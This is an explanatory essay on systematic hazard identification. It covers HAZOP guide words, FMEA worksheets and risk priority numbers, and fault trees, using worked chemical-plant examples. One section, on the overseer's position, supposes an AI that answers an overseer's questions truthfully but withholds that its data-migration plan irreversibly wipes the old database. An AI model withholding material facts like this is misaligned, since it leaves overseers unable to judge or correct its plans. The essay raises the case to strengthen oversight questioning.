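# Structured Hazard Identification as Systematic Questioning: HAZOP, FMEA, Fault Trees, STPA and the Questioning of AI Plans

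## What does it mean to question a system systematically?

Hazard identification means looking for ways a system could cause harm before it does. People who design chemical plants, aircraft, nuclear power stations and hospital procedures all do some version of it. Since the 1960s, much of this work has followed set procedures in which a team goes through a drawing, a parts list or a set of instructions piece by piece and applies the same short prompts to each piece. HAZOP, FMEA, fault tree analysis and STPA are four of the best-known procedures.

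A hazard is a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, distinguish it from the harm itself, which they call a loss, using the example of a nuclear power station. If the station releases radioactive material, whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and on how near the closest city is. The station's engineers may control neither, but they can control the release, so the release is the hazard and any deaths that follow are the loss. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from a looser definition, anything that can go wrong, which includes an automated bakery putting too many chocolate chips in its cookies. The narrower definition helps the team focus on conditions that somebody can design out.

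Identifying hazards is separate from estimating how likely or severe they are. It has to come first, because analysts can't estimate the probability of a hazard they haven't identified.

### From rules and free discussion to set procedures

Engineers used to rely heavily on rules and codes based on what had gone wrong before. Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a profile of a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, describes the first plant Kletz worked on. It had run for twelve years, everything that could go wrong had already gone wrong, and the foremen knew what to do. A plant that is still being designed has no foremen with that experience. In the same profile, the safety consultant Robin Turney explains that rules from past experience worked for conventional hazards but were not good enough for an industry with new processes and much larger plants. Techniques de l'Ingénieur,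 a French technical reference work, likewise presents HAZOP as a break with construction codes and safety reviews based on past events.

Asking a group of experienced people what might go wrong can turn up hazards that no rule mentions. But in unaided brainstorming of this sort, the participants' experience determines what they discuss, and they stop when they run out of ideas. Readers cannot tell from the meeting notes which parts of the plant nobody thought about.

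At ICI, a production manager named Ken Gee took a technique that the company used for examining management decisions and applied it to the design of a new phenol plant, three days a week for four months. Kletz regarded this as the first recognisable HAZOP, and recalled that it exposed many hazards and operating problems that the company would not otherwise have foreseen. His account is a recollection, and no second team brainstormed the same plant for comparison. *Unstructured brainstorming is not enough*, a hospital study in Israel, did compare team brainstorming with a checklist built on four questions, and concluded that the checklist identified hazards better. The researchers were also the people introducing the checklist, so the result needs some caution.

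Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, still lists brainstorming beside HAZOP, checklists and FMEA as a tool for finding hazards. The structured methods also depend on group discussion. When Taylor, Hansen and colleagues analysed a small methanol plant at the Danish firm Grindsted Products, they described their working meetings as "brainstorming groups" (*Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, 1982). But each safety analysis meeting had a secretary whose job was to hold the group to a rigid procedure and write down the results. The procedure gives the discussion a fixed order and leaves a record of what the group has covered.

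### The form the four methods share

Each of the four methods needs a system description, which may be a drawing, a component list, an operating procedure, a control diagram or a plan. It also needs a set of prompts, a rule for combining them with the description, and people who know enough to answer the resulting questions. We can call any procedure of this form a question generator. Rebstock similarly describes modern hazard analysis as "a formalized process for generating questions" about how a system behaves. He was writing about newer methods such as STPA, but the description also fits the older ones.

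For example, a plant's operating procedure might include the line "pump the feed from the storage vessel to the kettle". Applying the prompt NO to this line raises the question of what happens if no feed flows, and REVERSE raises the question of what happens if liquid runs back from the kettle to the vessel. Nobody needs to have thought of backflow beforehand, because combining the line with the prompt brings it up. The team then works out what could cause the backflow, what it would lead to, and whether anything in the design would stop it. If a description has 40 such lines and the team uses 7 prompts, applying every prompt to every line gives 280 questions, which the team can tick off.

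The methods differ mainly in what the team applies the prompts to.

- In HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, the team applies them to intentions, meaning what each part of the design should do, and looks for departures from them.
- In FMEA, failure modes and effects analysis, the team takes each component in turn and works out how it can fail and what follows.
- In fault tree analysis the team starts from one unwanted event, such as an explosion, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it.
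- In STPA, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, the team examines each control action, meaning a command that a person or a computer gives, and considers how it could be unsafe even when nothing has failed.

Rebstock says there is no guarantee that the questions are complete or the answers correct. But he expects the formal approach to bring out insights that would otherwise stay hidden, and he strongly emphasizes the training and skill of the people who do the work.

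### Completeness and discrimination

Judging a question generator requires knowing how many hazards it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Taylor and colleagues measure these with completeness and discrimination. They define completeness both as "the proportion of potential risk sources found by the analysis" and as the proportion of the actual risk that the analysis finds, with risk measured as expected loss. Discrimination is the proportion of the risk sources named by the analysis that later prove to be real.

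Suppose a plant has 50 real hazards. A team names 60, and 30 of those turn out to be real. Completeness in the first sense is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Discrimination is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The team missed 20 real hazards and spent time on 30 that did not exist. (Taylor refers to potential risk sources, but counting only the real ones keeps the two figures comparable.) In information retrieval, these measures are called recall and precision.

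The same analysis can look very different under the second sense of completeness. *Definitions and Terminology*, which traces the idea to a 1711 paper by Abraham de Moivre, defines risk as the expected value of the severity of harm, which is roughly how bad each outcome is, weighted by how probable it is. A hazard with a 1% chance each year of causing 10 million dollars of damage therefore carries an expected loss of 100,000 dollars a year. If one of the 50 hazards is of that kind and the other 49 each carry an expected loss of 1,000 dollars a year, the total is 149,000 dollars a year. A team that finds 30 of the small hazards has found 60% of the hazards and about 20% of the risk. A team that finds the large one and 29 small ones has also found 60% of the hazards, but about 87% of the risk.

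Discrimination matters because a team could miss very little simply by writing "this may be a threat" against every valve in the plant. Taylor and colleagues point out that confirming that something *is* a threat may take considerable further work. They also compared how many engineer hours each procedure took, because the project was meant to gather information for weighing the costs of risk analysis against its benefits. Their HAZOP meetings on the distillation unit took three people two six-hour days, or 36 person-hours, not counting work outside the meetings.

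It is harder to establish how many hazards there are in total. To say that a team found 30 of 50 hazards, someone has to know about all 50, and anyone who knew that would not need the analysis. Taylor and colleagues used three ways round this. The first was to analyse a narrow area exhaustively, for instance by listing every error an operator could make with a limited set of controls, and to compare other methods with that analysis. The resulting figure applies only to that area. The second was to compare the analysis with accounts of incidents at similar plants, which again limits the check to what has already happened. The third was to run the plant and see which hazards appeared, but this takes years, and a rare disaster may not occur even then. For this reason they called their account, written just after commissioning, a "Half Term Report". By then, ad hoc checks during commissioning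 had already led to extra safety equipment that the first analysis had not shown to be necessary.

In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, Taylor (1981) set analysts the target of knowing which types of hazard an analysis has found and which remain uninvestigated. They can aim for this without knowing the total number of hazards. The distillation study partly meets the target, because Taylor and colleagues told readers that they had looked only at normal production, not repair and maintenance, and had excluded the transport tanks and the ventilation dump tank.

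### "Have you thought of everything?"

In *Ontological Analysis*, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2005) puts the same difficulty as two questions, which he calls the completeness question: "Have you thought of everything?" and "If yes, how do you know?" He holds that common methods such as HAZOP and FMEA cannot answer it. His breakdown of HAZOP into steps shows why. The team chooses a representation of the system, lists the objects in it, then their properties, considers what happens when each property goes beyond what the design intends, and records any consequences for safety.

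Systematic questioning can miss things in two ways. First, the team may skip an object or property in the representation. Care can largely prevent this, and Ladkin's remedy is to write out every object, property and relation as a formal list, so that a gap in the questioning shows up as a gap in the list. Second, the representation may itself leave something out, in which case care with the prompts won't help. In the example of 40 lines and 7 prompts, a team that answers all 280 questions has covered everything in the description, but has asked nothing about a forty-first item that nobody wrote down.

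Leveson and Thomas describe a case of this kind from Washington State, where car ferries connect the islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The cars therefore disabled themselves during the crossing and could not be driven ashore, and ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. A drawing of a ferry would be very unlikely to include that device. Leveson and Thomas describe a system as an abstraction that the analyst conceives, and the analyst decides where its boundary lies.

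Ladkin thought that formal logic could shrink this second gap. His group had worked on a mobile-phone protocol, which they first described as a queue with one operation to add an item and one to remove it. This description was simple enough to be almost obviously right. They then added detail in small steps until they reached the real protocol, and a member of the group proved by hand, in about 100 pages, that each step was faithful to the one before. Only the first description was then open to doubts about completeness. That makes the question easier for people to examine, though somebody still has to judge whether the simple description is the right one. Ladkin conceded that other systems might not be so easy to describe, and he presented the extension of the approach to safety analysis as a set of beliefs. His method is also limited to accidents that can be expressed in the terms of the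 chosen description.

### The overseer's position

Taylor and Ladkin wrote about plants and protocols, so applying their terms to an AI system is an inference, though the terms fit fairly naturally. Suppose an AI proposes a plan to move a company's customer records to a new database over a weekend, and an overseer, who may be a person or a team, has to decide whether it goes ahead. The plan is the system description, the overseer supplies the prompts, and the AI answers them.

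An AI may be honest but not forthright, meaning that it answers questions truthfully but does not volunteer what nobody asked about. For example, an overseer asks whether any records will go missing in the move to the new database, and the AI correctly replies that none will. The AI may also know that the plan wipes the old database on Sunday night, so that nobody could reverse the move on Monday. The overseer will learn this by asking which steps are irreversible, but may otherwise approve the plan without knowing it.

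In a HAZOP meeting, a clumsy question often does no damage, because an engineer who knows the plant can say "no, but there is a problem with the valve next to it". An AI that is not forthright won't volunteer such information, either because it lacks the habit or because it has some reason to withhold it. The second of Ladkin's gaps may also be wider here, since the overseer is working from a description the AI wrote. If the overseer asks whether there is anything else worth knowing, a truthful answer depends on what the AI considers worth knowing, and the overseer would need to ask more specific questions to find out whether the two of them agree about that.

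## How do HAZOP guide words turn a design into questions?

HAZOP teams call their prompts guide words and each departure from the design a deviation. For example, applying the guide word NO to the flow in a pipe gives the deviation "no flow".

### From critical examination to an international standard

In the early 1960s ICI was building much larger plants than before, and some of them worked badly. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of start-up (Crawley, 2018, *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*). According to ASEMS's *HAZOP*, guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, ICI found that the quality of its existing review techniques depended too much on the people in each team, and it asked its method study experts for a formal procedure.

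Method study analyses a piece of work to find a better way of doing it, and critical examination was a way of questioning the work. Lihou (1990) traces the questions to two ICI authors, Elliott and Owen, who used What, How, When and Where, and added Why to stimulate further thought. HAZOP still challenged each part of an activity, but used guide words to do it. Crawley dates the phenol plant study to 1964 and the first run of the fully developed method, on a boiler plant, to 1968.

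The method spread beyond ICI in 1974. H. G. Lawley described it that April in the journal *Chemical Engineering Progress*, and later that year an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Soon afterwards the chemical engineers' professional institution offered the first courses outside ICI, taught by ICI tutors. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) records that the first course was fully booked. In 1977 the Chemical Industries Association published a guide based on a report by two ICI staff, and the International Electrotechnical Commission later issued a standard, IEC 61882. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, reports a survey of ten offshore operators, a large majority of whom said they had modified the 1977 guide.

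### From a drawing to a deviation

The team usually works from a piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's pipes, valves, vessels and instruments. Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment 9. HAZOP*, set out a procedure that comes to this:

1. Divide the design into nodes. A node is one place in the process, such as a pipeline, a vessel or a pump.
2. State the design intent, meaning what should happen at that node.
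3. Pick a parameter, such as flow, pressure or temperature.
4. Apply a guide word to the parameter to get a deviation.
5. Look for possible causes of the deviation.
6. Work out the consequences.
7. List the safeguards that already exist.
8. Record any action needed and who will take it, then go on to the next combination.

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) recommend a team of about five to eight, including designers and the people who will run the plant, under a chairperson independent of the operator. After applying all the guide words to a pipeline, the team marks it on the drawing with a coloured pen. The team's main task is to find problems, and it leaves difficult solutions for later so that the questioning can continue.

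It's easy to confuse a deviation with its cause. Lihoutech's *Hazard & Operability Studies* gives the example of a cooling system, where the water ceasing to circulate is a deviation and pump failure is a cause. If the team starts from "the pump fails", it already has a cause and has less reason to consider closed valves, blocked filters and empty tanks, which could also lead to "no flow".

The table below gives the seven standard guide words, followed by four timing and location prompts that Haugen and Rausand add. The last column applies them to an invented example, in which a pump moves 500 litres of dilute sulphuric acid from a storage tank to a reactor at 50 litres a minute. The reactor holds caustic soda solution, which the acid neutralises.

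| Guide word | Meaning | In the acid transfer |
|---|---|---|
| NO | Nothing that the design intends happens | No acid reaches the reactor |
| MORE | A quantity is too high | Acid flows at 100 litres a minute |
| LESS | A quantity is too low | Acid flows at 20 litres a minute |
| AS WELL AS | The intended thing happens, and so does something else | Another chemical arrives with the acid |
| PART OF | Only some of the intention happens | The liquid is mostly water, with too little acid in it |
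| REVERSE | The opposite of the intention happens | Liquid runs from the reactor to the tank |
| OTHER THAN | Something quite different happens | A different liquid comes down the pipe |
| EARLY / LATE | The timing is wrong | The transfer starts an hour late |
| BEFORE / AFTER | A step happens out of sequence | Acid goes in before the stirrer starts |
| FASTER / SLOWER | A step runs at the wrong speed | The transfer takes 5 minutes, or 20 |
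| WHERE ELSE | A flow has the wrong source or destination | Acid goes to the reactor next door |

### The acid transfer worked through

Neutralising caustic soda gives off heat. In this example, the reactor has a cooling jacket that can remove the heat as long as acid arrives at no more than 50 litres a minute.

The team starts with NO flow. The tank may be empty, a valve on either side of the pump may be closed, dirt may have blocked a filter, the pump may not start, or the pipe may have burst. These causes have different consequences. ASEMS describes a similar transfer, of fuel from a tanker to a ship, in which a closed inlet valve starves the pump of liquid and a closed outlet valve can make it overheat. Either can damage the pump and cause a leak, which here would be of acid. If the pipe has burst, acid pours onto the floor and the reactor gets none. The safeguards in the fuel example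 are the operator's training and a stop button near the pump, and the recommendations include an automatic cut-out and a checklist of valve positions.

Losing the feed to the reactor only leaves the batch alkaline, but a lost feed can be more serious in other processes. *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) reproduces an example from Trevor Kletz in which a reactor loses its hydrocarbon feed and polymer forms in a heat exchanger.

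MORE flow could occur if a control valve sticks open or an operator sets the flow to 100 litres a minute. The reactor then generates heat faster than the jacket can remove it, and the solution may boil and spray out of the vent. The existing safeguard might be a temperature alarm, but the team has to consider whether anyone could respond in time, since the transfer now takes only five minutes. MORE also applies to the total quantity. If nobody stops the pump after 500 litres, the reactor may turn acidic or overflow. The team might recommend a meter that closes the valve at 500 litres and a separate device that stops the pump at high temperature.

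REVERSE means that liquid flows from the reactor back into the acid tank. This could happen if the pump stops with its valves open while the pressure in the reactor is higher than in the tank. The contents could also siphon back if the reactor stands higher than the tank and its inlet pipe dips below the liquid. Caustic soda would then run into the acid tank and give off heat in a vessel with no cooling jacket. A non-return valve would help, and ASEMS recommends one against siphoning in the fuel example. Ending the inlet pipe above the highest liquid level would prevent siphoning without relying on a valve.

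AS WELL AS prompts the team to ask what else might be in the pipe. The previous job may have used it for bleach and left some behind. Acid and bleach together release chlorine, a poisonous gas. The team might recommend a separate pipe for acid, or flushing the shared pipe between jobs. It will find this hazard only if someone present knows that the two jobs share a pipe and how the chemicals react.

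For OTHER THAN, suppose the supplier fills the tank with concentrated acid by mistake. If the intended strength was 30% and the delivery is 98%, each litre contains about five times as much acid, but the flow meter still shows the correct 50 litres a minute. Testing each delivery would catch the error. The guide word also covers start-up, shutdown and maintenance, so the team should consider a fitter who opens the pump while the pipe is full of acid.

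Each of these deviations starts from one thing going wrong, and ASEMS lists this focus on single failures as a limitation of HAZOP. Pumfrey says the team should consider other contributing factors when it works out consequences. A good team would then notice that a modest excess of acid becomes dangerous if the cooling water is also off, but no guide word in the list produces that combination.

The team also has to question its own recommendations. In a sample study of a fictional kerosene refinery, published by the New South Wales Department of Planning, the team suggests a surge tank to give hot oil room to expand. The tank needs a vent, but the vent can let in moisture, and water in the oil could cause a steam explosion when the oil is reheated. The design therefore also includes a nitrogen supply to keep moisture out.

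### Cutting down 1,400 questions

A plant with 40 nodes, 5 parameters and 7 guide words gives 40 × 5 × 7 = 1,400 raw questions. At three minutes each, they would take 70 hours. Haugen and Rausand advise against sessions longer than two hours, so the team would need at least 35 sessions.

Many combinations, such as "reverse temperature", make no sense. Crawley recommends drawing up a matrix of the realistic combinations beforehand, using records of past accidents. The New South Wales guidelines reprint such a list from an engineering company. It has four deviations for flow (high, low, zero and reverse), three for level, two each for pressure and temperature, and three for impurities. That makes 14 combinations for five headings instead of 35. For 40 nodes, there would be 560 questions, which would take 28 hours at the same pace.

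The team can deal with many of the remaining questions quickly because the deviation has no plausible cause or its consequences are trivial. It can also refer back to an earlier answer. In the kerosene study, the entry for zero flow comes below the one for low flow and reads "as above". Rushton and colleagues see this repetition as useful because it gives the team "two bites of the cherry", but they say it also makes meetings tedious and can reduce people's interest in suggesting causes. A shorter list therefore saves time and attention, but gives the team fewer second chances to find something it missed.

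Some teams also shorten the minutes by recording only the deviations that need attention. The New South Wales Department of Planning accepts this in most cases, provided the team still records existing safeguards, so that nobody later removes one without knowing its purpose. Pumfrey prefers a complete record with a reason for every dismissal. His position is stronger when an outsider has to judge the study, because a short record looks the same whether the team considered "reverse flow" and dismissed it or never discussed it.

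### How much depends on the team's imagination

The New South Wales guidelines claim that guide words ensure the questions will explore "every conceivable way" in which operation could depart from the design. Rushton and colleagues are more cautious, crediting HAZOP with a potentially high level of completeness but saying that achieving it depends critically on how skilfully the leader and team interpret the words. Some guide words are catch-alls that are hard to apply thoroughly. In the acid transfer example, OTHER THAN only prompts the team to think of something else, and the two answers above came from general knowledge about deliveries and maintenance.

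Even a vague guide word can help a team find a problem. Crawley describes a study of a diverter for the Clyde oil platform in the North Sea, a device that vents shallow pockets of high-pressure gas during drilling. The guide word AS WELL AS led the team to see that the design was unreliable and that its bends would erode, and the platform got a simpler design. He also describes an investigation into the collapse of a water tank on an offshore platform. After testing and rejecting several explanations, the investigators ran a HAZOP on the drawings. At one guide word, a team member slowly worked out that liquid could collect in the sloping vent line, block it, and let a vacuum form in the tank. The team already knew that the tank had collapsed, and Crawley thinks a HAZOP before the accident would probably not have found this.

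Reading out deviations by rote gives people less chance to think in this way. Crawley complains that in the 1980s many chairpersons repeated the combinations "in a staccato manner" and applied every guide word even where it was meaningless, which wasted time and prompted little discussion. He prefers a facilitator who notices a raised eyebrow or a slight shake of the head and draws that person in. He also says teams missed possible outcomes when they reused the prompts for a continuous process on a batch process, which runs as a series of separate steps.

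Pumfrey gives a clearer example of a fixed interpretation causing analysts to miss hazards. Functional failure analysis, a related method, includes the prompt "function provided incorrectly". Software analysts commonly took this to mean that the function delivers a wrong value, so they left out cases where it delivers the right value at the wrong time.

He also tried a detailed list on a team of five examining aircraft software. He had worked out in advance what each guide word should mean for each type of data. The members felt constrained and said they would have preferred a few general words that they could interpret themselves. Pumfrey concluded that guide words matter most as discussion starters, though he still saw a use for suggested meanings when several teams study parts of one large system. The preference for general words was one team's opinion after two days and seven data flows,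 with no second team for comparison. It also doesn't conflict much with Crawley's matrix, since Crawley wants people to build a new matrix for each process.

### Questions about steps

An operating procedure is a sequence of actions, so the questions have to be about actions. In a procedure HAZOP, the team breaks the procedure into steps, states the intention of each, and applies guide words to it. For a batch process, ASEMS adds that the team must know the state of the equipment at each step and what has to be true before the next one begins. An AI's plan is usually a sequence of actions too, so procedure HAZOP probably fits it better than the pipeline version does.

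The acid transfer could have six steps: fill the reactor with caustic soda solution, start the cooling water, start the stirrer, open the valves, pump 500 litres of acid, and stop the pump and close the valves. Action error analysis, a closely related method, examines what happens if the operator omits an action, does it too early, does it too late, or does it to the wrong object. Four errors and six steps give 24 questions. For instance:

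- If the operator omits the cooling water, the reactor overheats at the normal flow.
- If the operator starts the pump too early, before the stirrer, acid can collect unmixed. When the stirrer starts, several minutes' worth of heat may come out almost at once.
- If the operator stops the pump too late, too much acid goes in.
- If the operator opens the wrong valve, acid goes to another reactor.

These questions cover only cases where the written procedure is right and the operator departs from it. Haugen and Rausand list further guide words that also test the document itself, including UNCLEAR, INCORRECT INFORMATION and STEP IN WRONG PLACE. If the instructions say 5,000 litres instead of 500, an operator who follows them exactly will flood the reactor. Crawley reports a HAZOP of a written procedure that unexpectedly found the original procedure to be dangerous. Haugen and Rausand's list also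 has a prompt for interference from other people working nearby, which checking one operator's steps would not reveal.

### Questions about software

Inside a computer there is no pressure or temperature for the guide words to act on. At the University of York, Pumfrey developed a HAZOP variant called SHARD that applies them to flows of information. He treats each message as a service that should deliver a particular value at a particular time, which leaves five ways for it to go wrong. If a computer controls the acid transfer, they might look like this:

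- Omission: the command to stop the pump never arrives, and acid keeps flowing.
- Commission: the computer sends a start command that nobody wanted, while a fitter has the pump open.
- Early: the stop command arrives after 300 litres, and the batch stays alkaline.
- Late: the stop command arrives after 600 litres.
- Value: the flow meter reports 5 litres a minute when the true figure is 50, so the computer opens the valve further.

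Each guide word can have several meanings. A flow meter that sends a reading every second might miss one reading, miss every third one, or stop altogether, and the computer may cope with the first but not the last. The categories also overlap. In a system that works in fixed cycles, a message so late that it arrives in the next cycle counts as an omission in the first cycle and a commission in the second. Pumfrey doesn't mind which label the analysts choose, provided they are consistent.

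He advises starting with the computer's outputs and working back to its inputs, because the computer can contribute to a hazard only through its outputs. If no failure of a particular output is dangerous, the analysts need to spend little time on anything that feeds only that output. In a study of a car braking system, two researchers still spent about 300 person-hours on 73 deviations in nine main data flows, partly because changes to the design forced them to redo much of the analysis.

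In a trial at British Aerospace Airbus, SHARD revealed a problem that the project's developers had found only when they tested the equipment. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warned that this one discovery distorted the figures, and thought it more realistic to say that SHARD cost about as much as other methods.

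## What do failure modes analysis and fault trees ask, and what can they not ask?

A HAZOP team starts from a deviation and works back to its causes and forward to its consequences. FMEA works mainly forward from a failed component, and fault tree analysis works mainly backward from an accident. In *Fault Tree Handbook*, Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) reduce the forward methods to the question "What happens if...?" and compare the backward approach to Sherlock Holmes reconstructing a crime.

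### The failure modes worksheet

FMEA is the older method. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces it to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems and a similar one that the US Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics introduced in 1955. Aerospace engineers adopted it in the 1960s, and by the 1970s it was used in civil aviation, car making and offshore oil exploration.

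*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave an unacceptably low probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home. The result discouraged NASA from further calculations of this kind until after the Challenger accident in 1986. In the meantime, NASA relied on FMEA and other methods that did not require probabilities.

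The analyst fills in a worksheet, one row for each way in which a component can fail. Layouts vary, but these columns are typical:

- Item: the component.
- Function: what it is supposed to do.
- Failure mode: the way in which it stops doing that.
- Cause: what could bring the failure about.
- Effect: what then happens to the rest of the system.
- Detection: how anyone would notice.
- Severity: how bad the effect is, often as a rank from 1 to 10.

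Suppose the plant in the acid transfer example now has an automatic valve in the pipe, which closes when a meter has counted 500 litres. As a backup, a level switch stops the pump if the reactor gets too full. Three rows for the valve might look like this:

| Item | Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid valve | Opens to start the transfer, closes at 500 litres | Stuck closed | Dirt, corrosion | No acid reaches the reactor and the batch stays alkaline | The meter reads zero | 3 |
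| Acid valve | As above | Stuck open | Corrosion, a jammed actuator | Acid flows past 500 litres until the level switch stops the pump, and the batch is spoiled | The meter keeps counting | 5 |
| Acid valve | As above | Leaks when closed | A worn seal | Acid drips in between batches, while the stirrer and cooling are off | The leak is too small for the meter | 6 |

The same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on whose worksheet it is in. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a valve that can't open. The valve's designer would list this as a failure mode, the designer of the actuator that moves the valve would list it as an effect, and the designer of the fuel system around it would list it as a cause. Analysts therefore have to decide how finely to divide the system before they start.

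The FMEA worksheet has no equivalent of HAZOP's guide words to suggest failure modes. The University of Bremen's *Hazard Analysis Methods* notes that FMEA assumes the analysts already know the failure modes. That assumption is reasonable for a valve with decades of service records, but much less so for a new kind of component.

Separating the failure modes can still change the answer a great deal. Vesely and colleagues consider two amplifiers connected in parallel, either of which can do the job alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and multiplying these gives a 1 in a million chance that both fail. But 5% of an amplifier's failures are short circuits, which disable the whole system even if the other amplifier works. Another 5% come from 28 less common modes, which Vesely and colleagues cautiously treat as equally serious. One amplifier failure in ten therefore disables the system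 despite the backup, and the chance of losing the system to a single failure is about 1 in 5,000, or 200 times the first figure.

### Multiplying the ranks

A large worksheet can have thousands of rows, so teams need a way to decide which to deal with first. Many use the risk priority number, or RPN. The team ranks each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (where 10 means very hard to detect), and multiplies the three. If the leaking valve gets 6, 5 and 8 (an RPN of 240) and the valve stuck open gets 5, 3 and 2 (an RPN of 30), the team works on the leak first. Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014) adapts the ranks to weapon systems, where severity becomes the threat to the mission, and allows extra weight on whichever rank matters most.

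*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed", mainly because the ranks are ordinal numbers, which put things in order without measuring the distance between them, like finishing positions in a race. As an article in Quality Digest explains, even adding such numbers only makes sense if every step on the scale is the same size. The steps on a traditional occurrence scale are very unequal. Rank 4 stands for about 1 failure in 2,000 and rank 8 for about 1 in 8, so going from 4 to 8 doubles the RPN but makes the failure about 250 times as likely.

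The multiplication has some odd consequences:

- A failure that could kill someone but is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A minor nuisance that is more common and harder to detect might score 2 × 5 × 4, which is also 40.
- Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur at all, and there are none between 900 and 1,000. A gap between two scores therefore says little about the difference in risk.
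- Raising the detection rank by one point adds 4 to the RPN if the other two ranks are both 2, and 100 if they are both 10.

The method's critics concede that it is easy to apply. It seems tolerable when a team only wants a rough order of work, if the team also reviews every high-severity row, whatever its RPN. However, no scoring system can rank a failure that the team has not entered in the table.

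### Asking about one component at a time

The plant's level switch needs its own row. Its failure mode is that it doesn't stop the pump, which has no effect because the valve closes at 500 litres. In the row for the valve stuck open, the effect is one spoiled batch, because the level switch stops the pump. Both rows are correct, but in each one the analyst assumed that the other device works. Neither row includes what happens if the valve sticks open while the switch is broken, which is that acid overflows onto the floor.

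FMEA is designed to consider failures one at a time. Ericson (1999) describes it as "single thread analysis", and Stamatelatos and colleagues say that it does not consider combinations of faults. The National Academies' *Illustrative Risk Analysis Methods* adds that an FMEA normally covers equipment and leaves out human actions, interactions between systems, and common-cause failures. A team could reasonably add rows for operators' mistakes, but it would still consider them one by one.

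Harm can also occur when nothing has failed. If somebody sets the meter to 5,000 litres instead of 500, the valve will stay open as designed. Vesely and colleagues describe a system with a one in a million chance each month of being out of action because of a hardware failure. Engineers also switch it off for five minutes every month to check it. Five minutes is about 0.00012 of a month, so the system is over a hundred times more likely to be unavailable because of the check than because of a failure. An FMEA of the hardware would not reveal this, because there is no failed part to list in the first column.

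Thomas offers a less clear-cut case from the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. Workers pressure-tested the well and reported that it had passed when oil was already seeping in. Earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key instrument reading invalid. The workers had followed the required procedure, and Thomas concludes that nothing had failed. But a clogged pipe is arguably a failure, and an FMEA might well have included it. Thomas accepts that such a method could have directed engineers towards preventing clogs, but he argues that it would have hidden a better remedy, which was to fit equipment that detects a clog and change the procedure to use it.

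FMEA can also waste effort. Thomas points out that analysts examine harmless failures in as much detail as dangerous ones, because they don't know which are which until they reach the effects column.

### From an accident back to its causes

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in 1961 for the US Minuteman missile programme, under an Air Force contract. According to Thomas, electrical and mechanical parts often failed at the time, and engineers had no method for analysing all the combinations of failures that could launch a missile by accident. Bell first demonstrated the method on the launch control system, and the contractors Boeing and AVCO later extended it to the whole of Minuteman II.

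The analyst puts the accident at the top of a fault tree as the top event, writes the events that could cause it below, and joins them with gates. With an AND gate, the event above happens only if all the events below it happen, while with an OR gate any one of them is enough. The analyst repeats this for each cause until reaching basic events, which need no further breakdown.

Thomas reproduces a fault tree from the Bell study for the bursting of a hot water tank. The tank bursts if the relief valve fails to lift AND the gas keeps burning. The gas keeps burning if the temperature sensor fails to signal the controller, OR the controller fails to operate the gas valve, OR the gas valve fails to close.

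Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to "think small" and trace causes back only one step at a time. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst should consider the next valve up the pipe rather than jump to a burst main in the street. The small steps make it harder to overlook an intermediate cause.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is needed to do so. In the water tank, failures of the relief valve and the sensor form a minimal cut set. Failures of the relief valve, the controller and the gas valve also form a cut set, but not a minimal one, because the tank would still burst if either the controller or the gas valve were working. The tree has three minimal cut sets, and failure of the relief valve is in all of them, which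 makes the valve the obvious part to improve.

Minimal cut sets list the combinations of failures that FMEA leaves out because it considers each failure separately. Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, describes a tank supplied by two pumps, either of which can supply enough water alone. Each pump can fail for four reasons, so an analyst can read 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of causes off the tree that would leave the tank without enough water. A minimal cut set with only one event shows that a single failure can cause the accident.

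Fault trees can also include events in which no component breaks. In an example from Stamatelatos and colleagues, one half of a drawbridge suddenly rises because the operator gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge responded correctly to the command, so it has not failed, but its movement is still a fault and belongs in the tree.

### How one shared cause changes the total

If analysts know the probability of each basic event, they can estimate the probability of the accident. Take "acid spills from the reactor during a transfer" as the top event. This happens if A and B both occur or if C occurs:

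- A: the valve fails to close. The probability is 0.01 per transfer.
- B: the level switch fails to stop the pump. The probability is 0.01.
- C: the reactor wall cracks. The probability is 0.00001.

Assuming that A and B are independent, the chance of both is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Adding C gives about 0.00011, or 110 spills in a million transfers. (Strictly, the analyst should subtract the tiny chance that both routes occur at once.)

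Now suppose that the valve and the level switch both depend on the same control computer, and that it freezes in one transfer in a thousand. When it freezes, the valve stays open and the pump keeps running. Call this event D. The first route to a spill is now "(A or D) and (B or D)", which simplifies to "(A and B) or D". D is a minimal cut set by itself, and the total becomes

0.0001 + 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00111.

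The total is about ten times as high as before. The error came from not asking what the valve and the switch had in common. The figures for A, B and C were correct, and the analyst had combined them correctly.

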